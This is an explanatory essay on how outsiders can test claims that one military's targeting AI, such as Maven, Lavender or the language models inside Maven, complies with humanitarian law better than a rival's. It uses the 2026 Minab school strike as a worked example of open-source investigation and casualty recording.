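# Checking claims that one military's AI complies with humanitarian law better than another's

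## The rules, the systems and the problem of access

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find, rank and attack targets, and their governments often say that the technology spares civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross doubts this, writing in its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) that such technologies often increase the risks to civilians. Some governments also say that their own AI complies with the law of war better than an adversary's, and the adversary may say the reverse. Neither side opens its systems to inspection, so other states, courts and human rights groups must judge these claims from whatever evidence gets out.

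### The three rules

International humanitarian law (IHL) is also called the law of armed conflict or the law of war. Most disputes about targeting concern three of its rules.

Distinction is the rule that a party may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. A missile crew loading a launcher is a lawful target, but the baker who sells the crew bread is not, even if his phone is next to theirs every morning.

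Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose two soldiers run a radio relay on the roof of an apartment block where sixty families are asleep. The relay is a military objective, but bringing down the block to disable it would almost certainly be excessive. The rule has no numerical threshold for "excessive", and compliance depends on what the attacker expected beforehand.

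The duty to take precautions in attack requires militaries to do what is feasible to verify targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. One such precaution is checking recent imagery to make sure that a building on an old target list is still a barracks. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that a preliminary US military assessment found that intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school.

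These duties fall on the parties to a conflict and on the people who plan and decide attacks, not on software. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, bases the duties on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and on the Red Cross's study of customary law. Customary law matters here because it binds every state, including the United States and Israel, which have not ratified the protocol.

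How much a party must do depends on what is "feasible", a word that militaries and their critics read differently. A commander can fairly say that a mobile launcher will be gone in ten minutes and that nobody can check everything in that time. Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility varies with circumstances, but argues that a party may not choose a faster method of attack and then use the resulting time pressure as an excuse. *Testing the Limits*, by Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, and the international lawyer Jessica Dorsey, argues that where technology makes extra precautions possible, it can raise the standard by which its owner is judged. On that reading, the same rule may require more of the better-equipped of two militaries.

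### From sensor to strike

Militaries use AI at several points in an attack. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the US data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pieces together how the system works from public demonstrations, company documents and interviews.

The process starts with data from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted communications. In a step called object detection, computer-vision models search the images for objects such as vehicles and launchers, and Maven puts a yellow box around each one it finds. A mistake here, such as labelling a water truck as a launcher, immediately threatens distinction. The software then combines the detections with other data on a single map, a step called fusion. According to CSIS, the US command for the Middle East fed 179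 data sources into its version in 2024. Fusion saves a lot of labour, but it puts stale records on the same screen as fresh ones, where they may look equally reliable.

The next step is target nomination, in which staff can request lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and the system ranks them by importance. Nominating a person is harder than nominating a radar because the software has to infer from data about someone's life that he belongs to an armed group, and this is where the baker's phone becomes a problem.

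Somebody must also estimate the civilian harm. Software can help by showing where civilians are and what stands near the target, and the Pentagon says it has built a layer for Maven that does this. In a report to Congress, it also said that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified this and that a faster estimate is not necessarily better. Both objections are right, though a quick estimate may still be better than none. Even with a perfect forecast of deaths, someone would still have to judge proportionality by weighing those deaths against the military advantage.

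Maven then proposes aircraft or other units for the strike and compares them by distance, fuel and time to target. It also suggests munitions, which bears on precautions because a smaller warhead may destroy the target without destroying the house next door. A person orders the attack. Some weapons also carry terminal guidance software, which recognises the target in a camera image and steers the weapon over the last stretch. Afterwards, sensors record the result. A wrong damage report can lead to a second strike because, according to Klare, the system can turn these reports into new target lists within minutes.

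Since late 2024 Maven has also included a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Staff can ask it questions in ordinary English, or have it summarise intelligence reports or suggest courses of action. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS said that such models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections.

Whether these systems help civilians depends largely on how a military uses the time they save. Maven's founding director has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. In exercises, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. A military could use that gain to check each target more carefully, which is the best argument for the technology, or to strike more targets. In *How Trump's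 Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says that militaries currently deploy these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

Everything described so far, apart from terminal guidance, is a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action for a person who then decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone sent to patrol an area and hit any tank it finds is an autonomous weapon system, but a drone that steers itself into a tank its operator has marked is not, because the operator chose the target.

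In practice, the line between a human decision and a machine decision can be thin. A person who approves each recommendation after a glance formally makes the decision but may in effect be leaving it to the machine. People tend to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. Video of a drone hitting a truck also doesn't show whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

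### Who uses what

The United States has confirmed more about its military use of AI than any other state, but even this much official confirmation settles little about whether that use complies with humanitarian law. A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that Maven had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Every US combatant command uses it, according to Defense One (2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said publicly that US forces used Maven to conduct strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days (Breaking Defense, *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*). That is about 340 targets a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, confirmed the use of "advanced AI tools" without naming any and said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot (DefenseScoop,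 *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*).

The language model's role is much less clear. Press reports in March 2026 identified the model as Claude, made by the US company Anthropic. The Washington Post, as quoted by OODA Loop, relied on three people familiar with the system. According to The Decoder, the Post reported that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. But a source told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, while people ran the targeting. Both accounts may be true of different users or different weeks. The difference between the accounts matters a good deal for the law, because errors in a summary differ from errors in a target list, and different people should catch them.

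The claim that Claude was used in the campaign does have near-official support. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) paraphrases Stanley discussing how long it would take to start replacing the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran. The Pentagon moved to replace them after a quarrel over Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

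In a June 2026 court statement, Stanley discussed a different model, a government version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. He said Grok was deployed in Maven for purposes that included targeting. US forces had fired more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war, and he called this a testament to the efficiency that Grok had made possible. C4ISRNET (2026) reports that he did not explain how operators had used Grok in combat, and that the government filed the statement to help defeat a lawsuit over a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres.

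This is hard to reconcile with the earlier record. Five days before the war began, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that Claude had until then been the only model available on the military's most sensitive systems. A senior Pentagon official has also said that connecting a new model to classified networks takes a lot of work. Perhaps engineers installed Grok very quickly, or it ran in a less sensitive part of Maven, or the statement attributed the work of Maven as a whole to Grok. Nobody without access can tell which. By October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and moved to other models, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). So a claim about "American targeting AI" may refer to one set of software in March and another in October.

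For Israel, more of the detail comes from investigators and unnamed officers. Tech Brew reports that a former chief of staff of its armed forces said one AI system could generate around 100 targets a day, up from about 50 a year before. Human Rights Watch has documented four digital tools in use in Gaza, not all of them AI, and judged that they rely on faulty data. The most disputed system is Lavender. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that it flagged tens of thousands of people as suspected members of armed groups. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, often confirming only that the target was male, although they knew that some of the identifications were wrong.

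In the war between Russia and Ukraine, attention falls more on the weapons themselves than on target lists. Both sides field drones with some AI on board. Human Rights Watch lists Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Saker Scout among weapons that use AI in critical functions such as selecting a target, but it relies on press reports for both. It is not publicly known how often either has attacked without an operator's choice. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Ukraine had also opened its battlefield data to allies' AI models. The same month, Chinese state media showed a full demonstration of a drone-swarm system called Atlas. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, AI has become integral to targeting work in the Chinese, Russian, Ukrainian, British and American forces. For China, though, the public material consists of demonstrations, which leave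 no bombed sites to examine.

### What outsiders cannot see

An outside checker would want the system's code, its training data and any test results, which would show how the software ought to behave. To learn how it behaved in a particular attack, the checker would need logs of what the system recommended and with what confidence, what the operator saw on the screen, and how long the operator looked at it. The checker would also need the rules of engagement, which tell forces when they may fire and how much civilian harm a commander may accept, and the intelligence behind the target. Without that intelligence, an outsider often cannot tell whether the person attacked was a lawful target.

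States have serious reasons to withhold this information. An enemy who learns that a detector fails on launchers under wet netting will hide launchers that way. Publishing the intelligence behind a strike can expose an informant or show which phones a state can intercept. Contractors also guard their trade secrets. A less respectable reason is that a log might prove a violation, and outsiders usually cannot tell which reason explains a given refusal. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when reporters asked how Maven had performed in Iran. Openness is not growing. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts have had to urge the Pentagon's renamed AI office to publish the kind of information that its predecessor used to supply.

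Access would not solve every problem. Human Rights Watch distinguishes the secrecy that institutions impose from opacity in the technology itself, where people cannot tell how a model reached an output, or where an error arises from the way sensors, classifiers and screens interact. Missing paperwork is another kind of opacity. A state acting in good faith may therefore be unable to explain why its system proposed a particular house as a target.

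A fair amount of evidence is still public. Satellites photograph the damage, residents film it, and relatives name the dead. Officials boast, as the 13,000 figure shows. Companies publish demonstrations, budgets show what a ministry is buying, and occasionally a lawsuit on another subject, such as gas turbines, brings out a statement on targeting. Most of this evidence concerns attacks and their results, and much less of it concerns the software.

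Potential checkers differ in access and credibility. A rival state has its own satellites and intercepts, and probably the best view of any outsider, but it benefits from a finding against its enemy and will seldom publish how it got its evidence. A neutral state is more credible but usually has fewer sensors. Its neutrality may also be limited, since NATO allies use Maven themselves.

UN bodies can send investigators if they are allowed in, and the UN's name gives their reports weight. In 2021, a UN panel of experts drew attention to the reported use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, in Libya. Courts can sometimes order a government to hand over documents, but in practice these are mostly the government's own courts, where governments plead secrecy.

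Non-governmental groups do much of the work of counting the dead. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. It has also tested a claim about military AI from outside. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation with the news site The Intercept, found no evidence that early US military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Journalists can reach insiders, which the others rarely manage, but their readers then have to trust anonymous sources. The figure of 20 seconds per target in Gaza came from such sources. Checking it would require Lavender's logs, which the Israeli military holds.

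## What a claim of better compliance asserts

Officials seldom say outright in public that their AI complies with humanitarian law better than a rival's. They usually talk about their values or about keeping humans in charge, and leave listeners to draw the comparison. A checker first has to work out what the speaker has claimed.

### What officials have said

One of the bluntest American statements came in July 2023 from Lieutenant General Richard Moore, the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for plans and programs. Asked about autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, he said, "Our society is a Judeo-Christian society and we have a moral compass," and added that not everybody has one, according to Defense One (2023). He based this on American culture and cited no evidence about any military's attacks. Experts objected in Stars and Stripes (2023) that people from many religious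 and ethical traditions can work on the problems AI raises.

Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general and former deputy head of Army Futures Command, was more specific in 2026. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, he said that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were aiming to replace humans in decisions to strike. His example was a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. "That's what our adversaries are developing," he said, but offered no evidence. Another retired officer noted in the article that the United States has long used landmines, which cannot tell friend from foe either.

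Some American statements make no comparison with other militaries. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, told a Senate committee in 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." The CNN reporter Lyngaas adds in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that potential adversaries put much less emphasis on avoiding civilian casualties, but he cites nobody for this. Good Morning America (2026) carried a similar claim, that Russia introduces AI faster because it cares less about the risks to civilians. That may well be true, but it concerns Russia's motives and speed and does not show how many of either side's attacks are unlawful.

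Chinese criticism of the United States also focuses on human control. On March 11, 2026, a reporter asked Jiang Bin, the defence ministry's spokesman, about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of companies' AI and had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. China Daily (2026) reported that Jiang warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". He also referred to the film *The Terminator* and said that humans must stay in charge of military AI, according to the transcript in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. His only evidence was the press reports in the question, and he described no Chinese practice to compare with the American one.

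Russia makes a larger claim for the technology. In a June 2026 position paper for the UN, the Russian Federation (2026) wrote that AI "contributes to the observance of norms of IHL", including distinction, proportionality and precautions. It cited only the Secretary-General's report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025). The cited paragraph only summarises what governments had told the Secretary-General, which was that AI "could" improve compliance. Russia was one of those governments, so it may partly have been citing itself. In an undated statement, the Russian Foreign Ministry also said that suitable weapons can be more effective than human operators and make errors less likely. This compares machines with people, not Russia's AI with its rivals' AI.

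At the Security Council in May 2026, Russia's UN envoy accused Ukraine of a war crime over a strike on a dormitory and held up a photograph of the ruined building, according to a United Nations meeting summary. The accusation concerned a single attack and had nothing to do with AI.

Ukraine emphasises its rules. A deputy defence minister said in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that a human should take the final decision, though AI would make it "easier to decide". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that Ukraine's rules currently forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and that its military says it follows humanitarian law. The same article reports that a drone maker confirmed that ten autonomous quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a test two years earlier. Soldiers are lawful targets, but the quadcopters were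 instructed to destroy everything they encountered, which would have included civilians.

Israel told the UN in April 2025 that technologies such as AI "may also serve to advance adherence" to humanitarian law. It recommended legal reviews and a responsible human chain of command, but it gave no results from any system and did not compare itself with anyone else.

Some claims that circulate under a country's name do not come from its government. Litnarovych's *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces* traces the claim in its title to Russian military sources, including a pro-war channel, and notes that nobody has independently verified it.

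Many of these speakers talk about whether a human decides. That matters for responsibility, but human control is not the same as compliance. A colonel can personally order a strike on a hospital, and an automatic gun can shoot down missiles over empty ocean without harming any civilians.

### What a speaker has to specify

Governments have no agreed standard for judging such claims. China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration at a summit on responsible military AI in Spain, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI. In its June paper, Russia asked who determines whether a state's use of AI is "responsible", and by what criteria. A year earlier, Iran had complained to the UN that the term was too abstract and invited politics. Russia's question is fair, but Russia also wants to keep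 "reliability, explainability and traceability" out of the discussion, and those are among the criteria that might be used to answer it.

A speaker has to settle four things to make a comparative claim testable. One is what to compare, which could be a model (the software alone), a system in use (with its data, its operators and the time they have), or a whole force (including its rules of engagement and commanders). The verdict can differ depending on which is compared. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) argues that Israel's Lavender and Gospel, a second system that generates targets, could in principle pass a legal review of new weapons, and locates the problem mainly in how the Israeli military used them. The paper also notes that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that operators later used it for targeting, so even a sound verdict on a system can go out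 of date.

The speaker also has to say which rule the claim is about. Software that recognises tanks reliably helps with distinction but cannot judge, as proportionality requires, whether destroying a tank would justify the expected harm to the family next door. A force may even comply better with one rule and worse with another, for instance if better image recognition reduces mistaken identities but the faster pace leaves less time for precautions.

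A claim of better compliance also needs a measure, such as unlawful attacks, civilian deaths or skipped checks. A count needs a total to compare it with, because a force that carries out ten unlawful attacks out of twenty is very different from one that carries out ten out of two thousand.

Finally, the claim must specify the situations it covers, including the places, dates and kinds of target. Assaad and Dorsey doubt that anyone could assemble a dataset covering every aspect of a battlefield, so even a tester with full access would have to choose which situations to examine. Moore's remark specifies none of the four elements. Coffman at least described a type of weapon, a gun that fires at movement, but he did not say where it would be placed. Such a gun might be lawful in a sealed border strip but unlawful in a village.

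### Three meanings of "better"

Most literally, better compliance means that a smaller share of attacks are unlawful. If force A breaks the law in 8 attacks out of 400 and force B in 30 out of 500, A's share is 2 percent and B's is 6. It is hard to decide which attacks to count as unlawful. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told CNN that an investigation of the Minab school strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. A disastrous attack can therefore be an honest and lawful mistake. Firing a missile at a crowded market is unlawful even if the missile misses and hurts nobody.

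"Better" may also mean less civilian harm. Most people care about this most, and outsiders can see more of it, but the total depends on how many attacks a force makes. Michael Kurilla, who commanded US forces in the Middle East until 2025, has said that the system he helped build could handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours. Suppose a force without AI makes 50 attacks a day and kills 0.4 civilians per attack, or 20 a day. With AI, it makes 1,000 attacks a day and kills 0.1 civilians per attack, or 100 a day. Deaths per attack have fallen by three quarters, but daily deaths have risen fivefold. A defence minister could quote the first figure and an aid agency the second, and both would be correct. The minister might add that the faster campaign would end the war sooner, in which case the right comparison would be total civilian deaths over the whole war.

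Third, the claim can mean that one force's procedures are more reliable, in that it more consistently verifies its targets, estimates the harm, records its reasons and investigates its mistakes. This is worth comparing because a force with good procedures is likely to behave decently in its next war as well, whereas a low death toll may be luck. Some of the relevant documents are public. Britain told the UN that it had published instructions in November 2024 for applying its ethical principles to defence AI. *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), from the Swiss humanitarian organisation Geneva Call, draws on a 2017 Ukrainian defence ministry order about applying humanitarian law. The US directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. Such documents don't show whether a force follows its procedures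 in combat, and consistently following a lax procedure is little evidence of better compliance.

### Better than a rival, or better than without AI

Israel's statement to the UN concerned what AI can do for any force that uses it, while Moore was talking about America's enemies. These are separate comparisons, and evidence for one does little to support the other. For example, the share of a force's attacks that are unlawful could fall from 10 percent to 6 after it adopts AI, while its enemy's share stands at 3. AI would have improved the force's compliance, but its unlawful share would still be twice its enemy's. A careful force could also comply less well with AI and still comply better than a brutal opponent.

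Civilians often die because somebody misread an image, trusted an old list or did not know that a family had moved in. The case that AI can reduce this harm is that these are failures of information, and software can get through far more information than a tired staff officer can. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces were often "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Some of that information presumably concerned civilians.

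In Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, a former member of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre describes tools that would help protect civilians. One is a list of protected sites that updates itself as conditions change. Others would model what happens to hospitals and water supplies when a strike cuts the power, correct bias in targeting, or speed up assessment of civilian harm after an attack. The first tool might have flagged the school in Minab before anyone fired, by comparing the old map entry with recent imagery.

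Supporters of autonomous weapons add that soldiers sometimes shoot out of fear or anger, whereas a machine with no crew to protect can wait for a clearer view. Governments also told the UN that AI could make it easier to investigate civilian casualties and hold people responsible, which would give commanders another reason to take care.

It would be hard to dismiss any of this as a description of what AI could do.

 

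Whether any military has built such tools is a separate question. The Just Security article puts the Pentagon's 2026 AI budget at over $13 billion and finds no sign of dedicated money for tools that protect civilians or support compliance. It also argues that militaries know much less about civilians than about enemy forces, and no software can warn of a family missing from its data. Assaad and Dorsey point to reports from Gaza that systems generating large numbers of targets contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm. Those reports count against any claim that AI automatically helps, but they cannot show what the same army would have done without it. Comparing the army's conduct before and after it adopted AI is difficult because other things change at the same time.

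### Two thought experiments

Suppose that forces A and B buy the same classifier, software that labels people as fighters or civilians, and that it makes the same mistakes for both. A calls off a strike on an ordinary fighter if it expects more than one civilian to die, while B accepts up to fifteen. Comparing only the software would show no difference between them. But A does much less harm to civilians, and probably a smaller share of its attacks are unlawful, since fifteen civilian deaths for one ordinary fighter would be very hard to defend. Suppose also that B's officers write down an estimate of civilian deaths before every strike and have a lawyer sign it, while A's officers often guess. B's procedures are then more reliable than A's, even though its policy kills more civilians.

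In the other case, two forces are equally careful, but one fights in cities and the other at sea. Each makes 500 attacks, of which 5 are unlawful. The city force kills 200 civilians and the naval force kills 10. They tie on the share of unlawful attacks and on procedures, but the naval force looks twenty times better on civilian harm because there are fewer civilians at sea. If the two swapped places, the ranking would probably reverse.

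The naval force could become careless and still kill fewer civilians than the force fighting in cities. If its crews stopped checking for fishing boats and 15 of their attacks were unlawful, they might kill 30 civilians, compared with 200 in the cities. Comparing attacks in similar places would help, but a navy that has never fought in a city has no record there to compare.

### Whether the comparison matters in law

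A lawyer might object that all this effort is beside the point. The argument goes as follows:

1. Humanitarian law binds each party to a conflict, whatever the other party does.
2. An enemy's worse violation does not excuse a party's own violation.
3. The lawfulness of an attack therefore depends on the attacker's own conduct, including what its people knew and expected.
4. A comparative claim adds only information about the other side.
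5. So the comparison cannot change the verdict on any attack, and it is legally idle.

The first premise is secure. The Geneva Conventions require states to respect them "in all circumstances", and the Red Cross's study of customary law concludes that this duty does not depend on reciprocity. The second premise has one narrow complication, the old doctrine of reprisals, under which a state may sometimes break a rule to force an enemy back into compliance. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians, though not every state accepts that ban in full. Even where reprisals are still allowed, they must respond to a specific prior violation and meet strict conditions. A general claim that the enemy's AI complies less well would not satisfy these requirements.

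The fourth premise is slightly too strong. The duty to take precautions depends on what is feasible, and another force's practice can be evidence of what is feasible. If B, with similar equipment and under similar pressure, checks every building against imagery from the same day, A will struggle to argue that it could not have done the same. The comparison may help a court decide whether A met its legal duty, though it does not set that duty. With that exception, the argument holds for judging past attacks.

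Outside court, an ally has to decide whose intelligence to trust and whose aircraft to host. The Just Security article warns that neglecting data on civilians puts American military and intelligence cooperation at risk. States that export arms and belong to the Arms Trade Treaty must assess the risk that a buyer will commit serious violations. They assess each buyer separately, but a comparison helps them choose between buyers who pass, or between selling a weapon with AI and one without.

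Suppliers of software face a similar choice. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's February 27 rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. A company that agreed would still have to ask whether the supplier that replaced it would impose any limits, and whether the Pentagon would use that supplier's product more or less carefully.

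Voters mostly need to know how their own forces compare with and without AI, because they can influence whether those forces use it. Some Democrats in Congress have asked the Pentagon whether AI was partly at fault in Minab, and a finding that Iran's targeting is worse would not answer that question. For all these audiences, a comparison is safest when it comes with a separate judgement of whether each force meets the law's requirements, because otherwise being better than the enemy soon becomes an excuse for not meeting them.

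### A testable version

The claim "our military's AI respects the law better than theirs" is vague. One testable version would be: "Between March 1 and August 31, both forces used AI to nominate the targets of their air strikes on buildings in towns of more than 50,000 people, and a smaller share of our strikes than of theirs hit a building with no military use."

This claim compares two forces using their AI systems, and doesn't establish which side has the better model. It concerns the rule of distinction and the duty to verify targets. Its measure is a share of all air strikes on buildings, and it covers only the stated dates and places. It counts outcomes that those rules exist to prevent, rather than violations, because some of those outcomes will be honest mistakes. It also doesn't attribute the difference to AI, which would require a further comparison with similar strikes that the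 same force made without AI.

The claim could also be false. It would be if 4 percent of the speaker's strikes hit buildings with no military use and 3 percent of the enemy's did. To find out, someone would have to establish what each strike hit, who was using the site and whose weapon hit it.

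## Establishing what happened in an attack

Investigators who cannot visit a bombed building can often still use publicly available material, such as phone videos, satellite images, death notices and business listings, to work out what hit it, when, and who died there. Much of what outsiders know about attacks in closed or dangerous places comes from this work, called open-source investigation. The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on February 28, 2026 shows how much such investigations can establish, even though Iran kept most foreign journalists out and the United States has not formally accepted responsibility.

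### Saving the material and fixing the scene

People delete videos and platforms remove them, so investigators first save copies that can be verified later. The usual guide is the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2020. It advises investigators to save the web address, the whole page, the original file and any embedded data about how the file was made, and to record who collected it and when. They also compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of the file. A court can recompute the hash years later to check that the file is the same. The hash cannot show whether the video was authentic when it was saved, so investigators also check who posted it, whether the file shows signs of editing, and whether the scene fits other evidence.

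Investigators geolocate a video by matching what is visible in it with satellite images. A minaret, a bend in the road and a row of awnings together usually fit only one spot. Human Rights Watch verified 14 videos and photographs from the Minab strike and the rescue. One video showed the white lines of a football pitch, a volleyball net and brightly painted walls. Two more columns of smoke rose behind them, so the school was one of several buildings under attack.

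Shadows can give the time of day, and satellite images can bracket it. One image shows the Minab school intact at 10:23 a.m., and the first video of the aftermath appeared online at 11:47. Airwars (2026) collected witness accounts that narrow this range. A mother said that the school phoned at 11:08 and that the missile struck as her husband arrived at 11:20. An injured teacher put the first missile at about 11:16. Local media, citing Iranian officials, had reported 10:45, but a second family also remembers the school calling at 11, so the later time is more likely.

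Old satellite images matter as much as new ones here, because the school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. Human Rights Watch reviewed about 40 images from the past 25 years. Between February and September 2016, an inner wall went up between the school and the rest of the compound, a street entrance without a guard post opened, and two watchtowers near the school disappeared. By August 2017, the yard had a football pitch. Other analyses date the separation less precisely, to between 2013 and 2016, probably because they compared fewer images. An analyst can date a change only to the period between the last image without it and the first image with it.

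### The weapon and the attacker

Missiles leave recognisable debris, such as engine parts, fins and plates with part numbers, which specialists compare with reference photographs. After the Minab strike, Alireza Akbari published pictures of debris from the site. Experts at the Open Source Munitions Portal, which Airwars runs with the consultancy Armament Research Services, identified the debris as part of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile launched from ships and submarines. The investigative group Bellingcat geolocated a video from Iran's Mehr news agency showing a Tomahawk hitting the naval base while smoke was already rising from around the school. The New York Times (2026) verified the same video.

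Neither piece of evidence is conclusive alone. The video shows a hit on the base, not on the school, and anyone can move debris before photographing it, which matters when a party to the war controls the site. The pattern of damage makes both much harder to dismiss. Human Rights Watch counted at least eight direct hits on separate structures, and probably ten, some of which left small round holes in the roof. A stray or failing missile would not cause this pattern of damage. One of the holes was in the roof of a medical clinic that the IRGC had opened in January 2025. The hit on the clinic has drawn far less attention than the one on the school.

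A weapon identifies the attacker only when one side alone has it. The United States is the only party to this war known to have Tomahawks, but rival accounts have continued. ProPublica reports that on March 7 President Trump said, without providing evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". Israel's military said it was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. Iran's president still holds both the United States and Israel responsible, according to *‘We will never forget’* (2026), a late-November report by the Iranian state media outlet Press TV. He may mean that they are responsible for the war more than for the missile.

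American officials have come close to confirming that US forces carried out the attack. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two officials as saying that a preliminary military finding attributed it to US forces. In May, Admiral Cooper told a House committee that his staff had checked 39 reported incidents and that only Minab "correlated with a US strike". He called the site an active IRGC base and said the investigation was still going on.

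### Naming the dead

Casualty recording is the systematic documentation of the people killed or injured in each incident. The charity now called Every Casualty Counts published standards for it in 2016. Under these standards, recorders should publish their definitions and methods, keep a record of each incident that others can check, and correct mistakes openly.

The Minab figures show why definitions matter:

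| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Reported killed |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 | Iran's state broadcaster, within hours | 40 |
| February 28 | Governor of Minab | 51 students |
| March 1 | Iran's education ministry | 149 students |
| March 4 | Iranian state media | 168 people |
| March 11 | Iranian state media, in US press reports | at least 175 people |
| April 9 | Prosecutor of Minab County | 156 people |
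| October 8 | Airwars | 157 to 168 people |

Early counts rose because rescuers were still digging. They were also unreliable. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40 percent of the bodies could not at first be identified, and when people are counting parts of bodies, one child can easily enter a list twice. The prosecutor gave a lower figure after DNA tests. It consisted of 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus, which some recorders would not count as a separate death. Of the students, 73 were boys and 47 were girls, although most news reports describe a girls' school.

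Some of the confusion came from retelling. CNN and other outlets later reported a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, which they attributed to Iranian state media. The 168 looks like an earlier total for all deaths that was mistaken for the number of children. The number had also become a symbol. AP (2026) reports that Iran's footballers wore it on pins when they arrived for the World Cup, well after the prosecutor had reduced the toll.

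Airwars looked for independent sources for each name on the prosecutor's list, such as a relative's post, a funeral photograph or a sports club's notice, and at first matched 152 of them. Its minimum has since risen to 157 named people, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger. It excludes two more children because only one source names them. A few errors probably remain. For example, two entries are for boys called Amir Ali whose surnames differ in Persian only in the order of two letters, and they may well be the same child. Readers can spot this possible duplicate only because Airwars publishes its list, which is a good reason to prefer its figure to a round total from either government.

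### Grading confidence

Airwars then grades each incident. "Confirmed" means a party to the conflict has accepted responsibility for harming civilians. "Fair" means at least two credible sources report the harm and a strike nearby is confirmed or likely. A "weak" case rests on one source. A "contested" case has competing claims about who was responsible. Airwars marks a case "discounted" if the dead turn out to have been fighters or if someone else probably killed them. It grades the strike itself on a separate scale, and calls it "declared" only if the military acknowledges it.

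Airwars grades the Minab incident "fair" and the strike "likely", which may seem low given 157 names and an identified missile. Trump's denials don't make the case "contested", because Airwars ignores a state's statements about responsibility when it applies that grade, but only an American admission would raise the grade to "confirmed". A count of confirmed incidents therefore partly measures how willing a military is to admit them. Anyone comparing two militaries should include the "fair" cases, because otherwise the more honest military will look worse.

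### How the school became a target

People outside the US military could not have learned from the crater why the missile hit the school. The available explanation comes from officials, nearly all of them unnamed. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, the Defense Intelligence Agency sent Central Command, the headquarters running the war, outdated data in which a code labelled the building a military target, and officers used that data to create the coordinates.

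The first accounts were less consistent. One person told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the building had been listed as a factory and approved as a target, while another knew only of an arms depot in the area. An Iranian news agency has described a furniture and appliance workshop in the school's complex. This might explain why the building was listed as a factory, but nobody has shown that it does.

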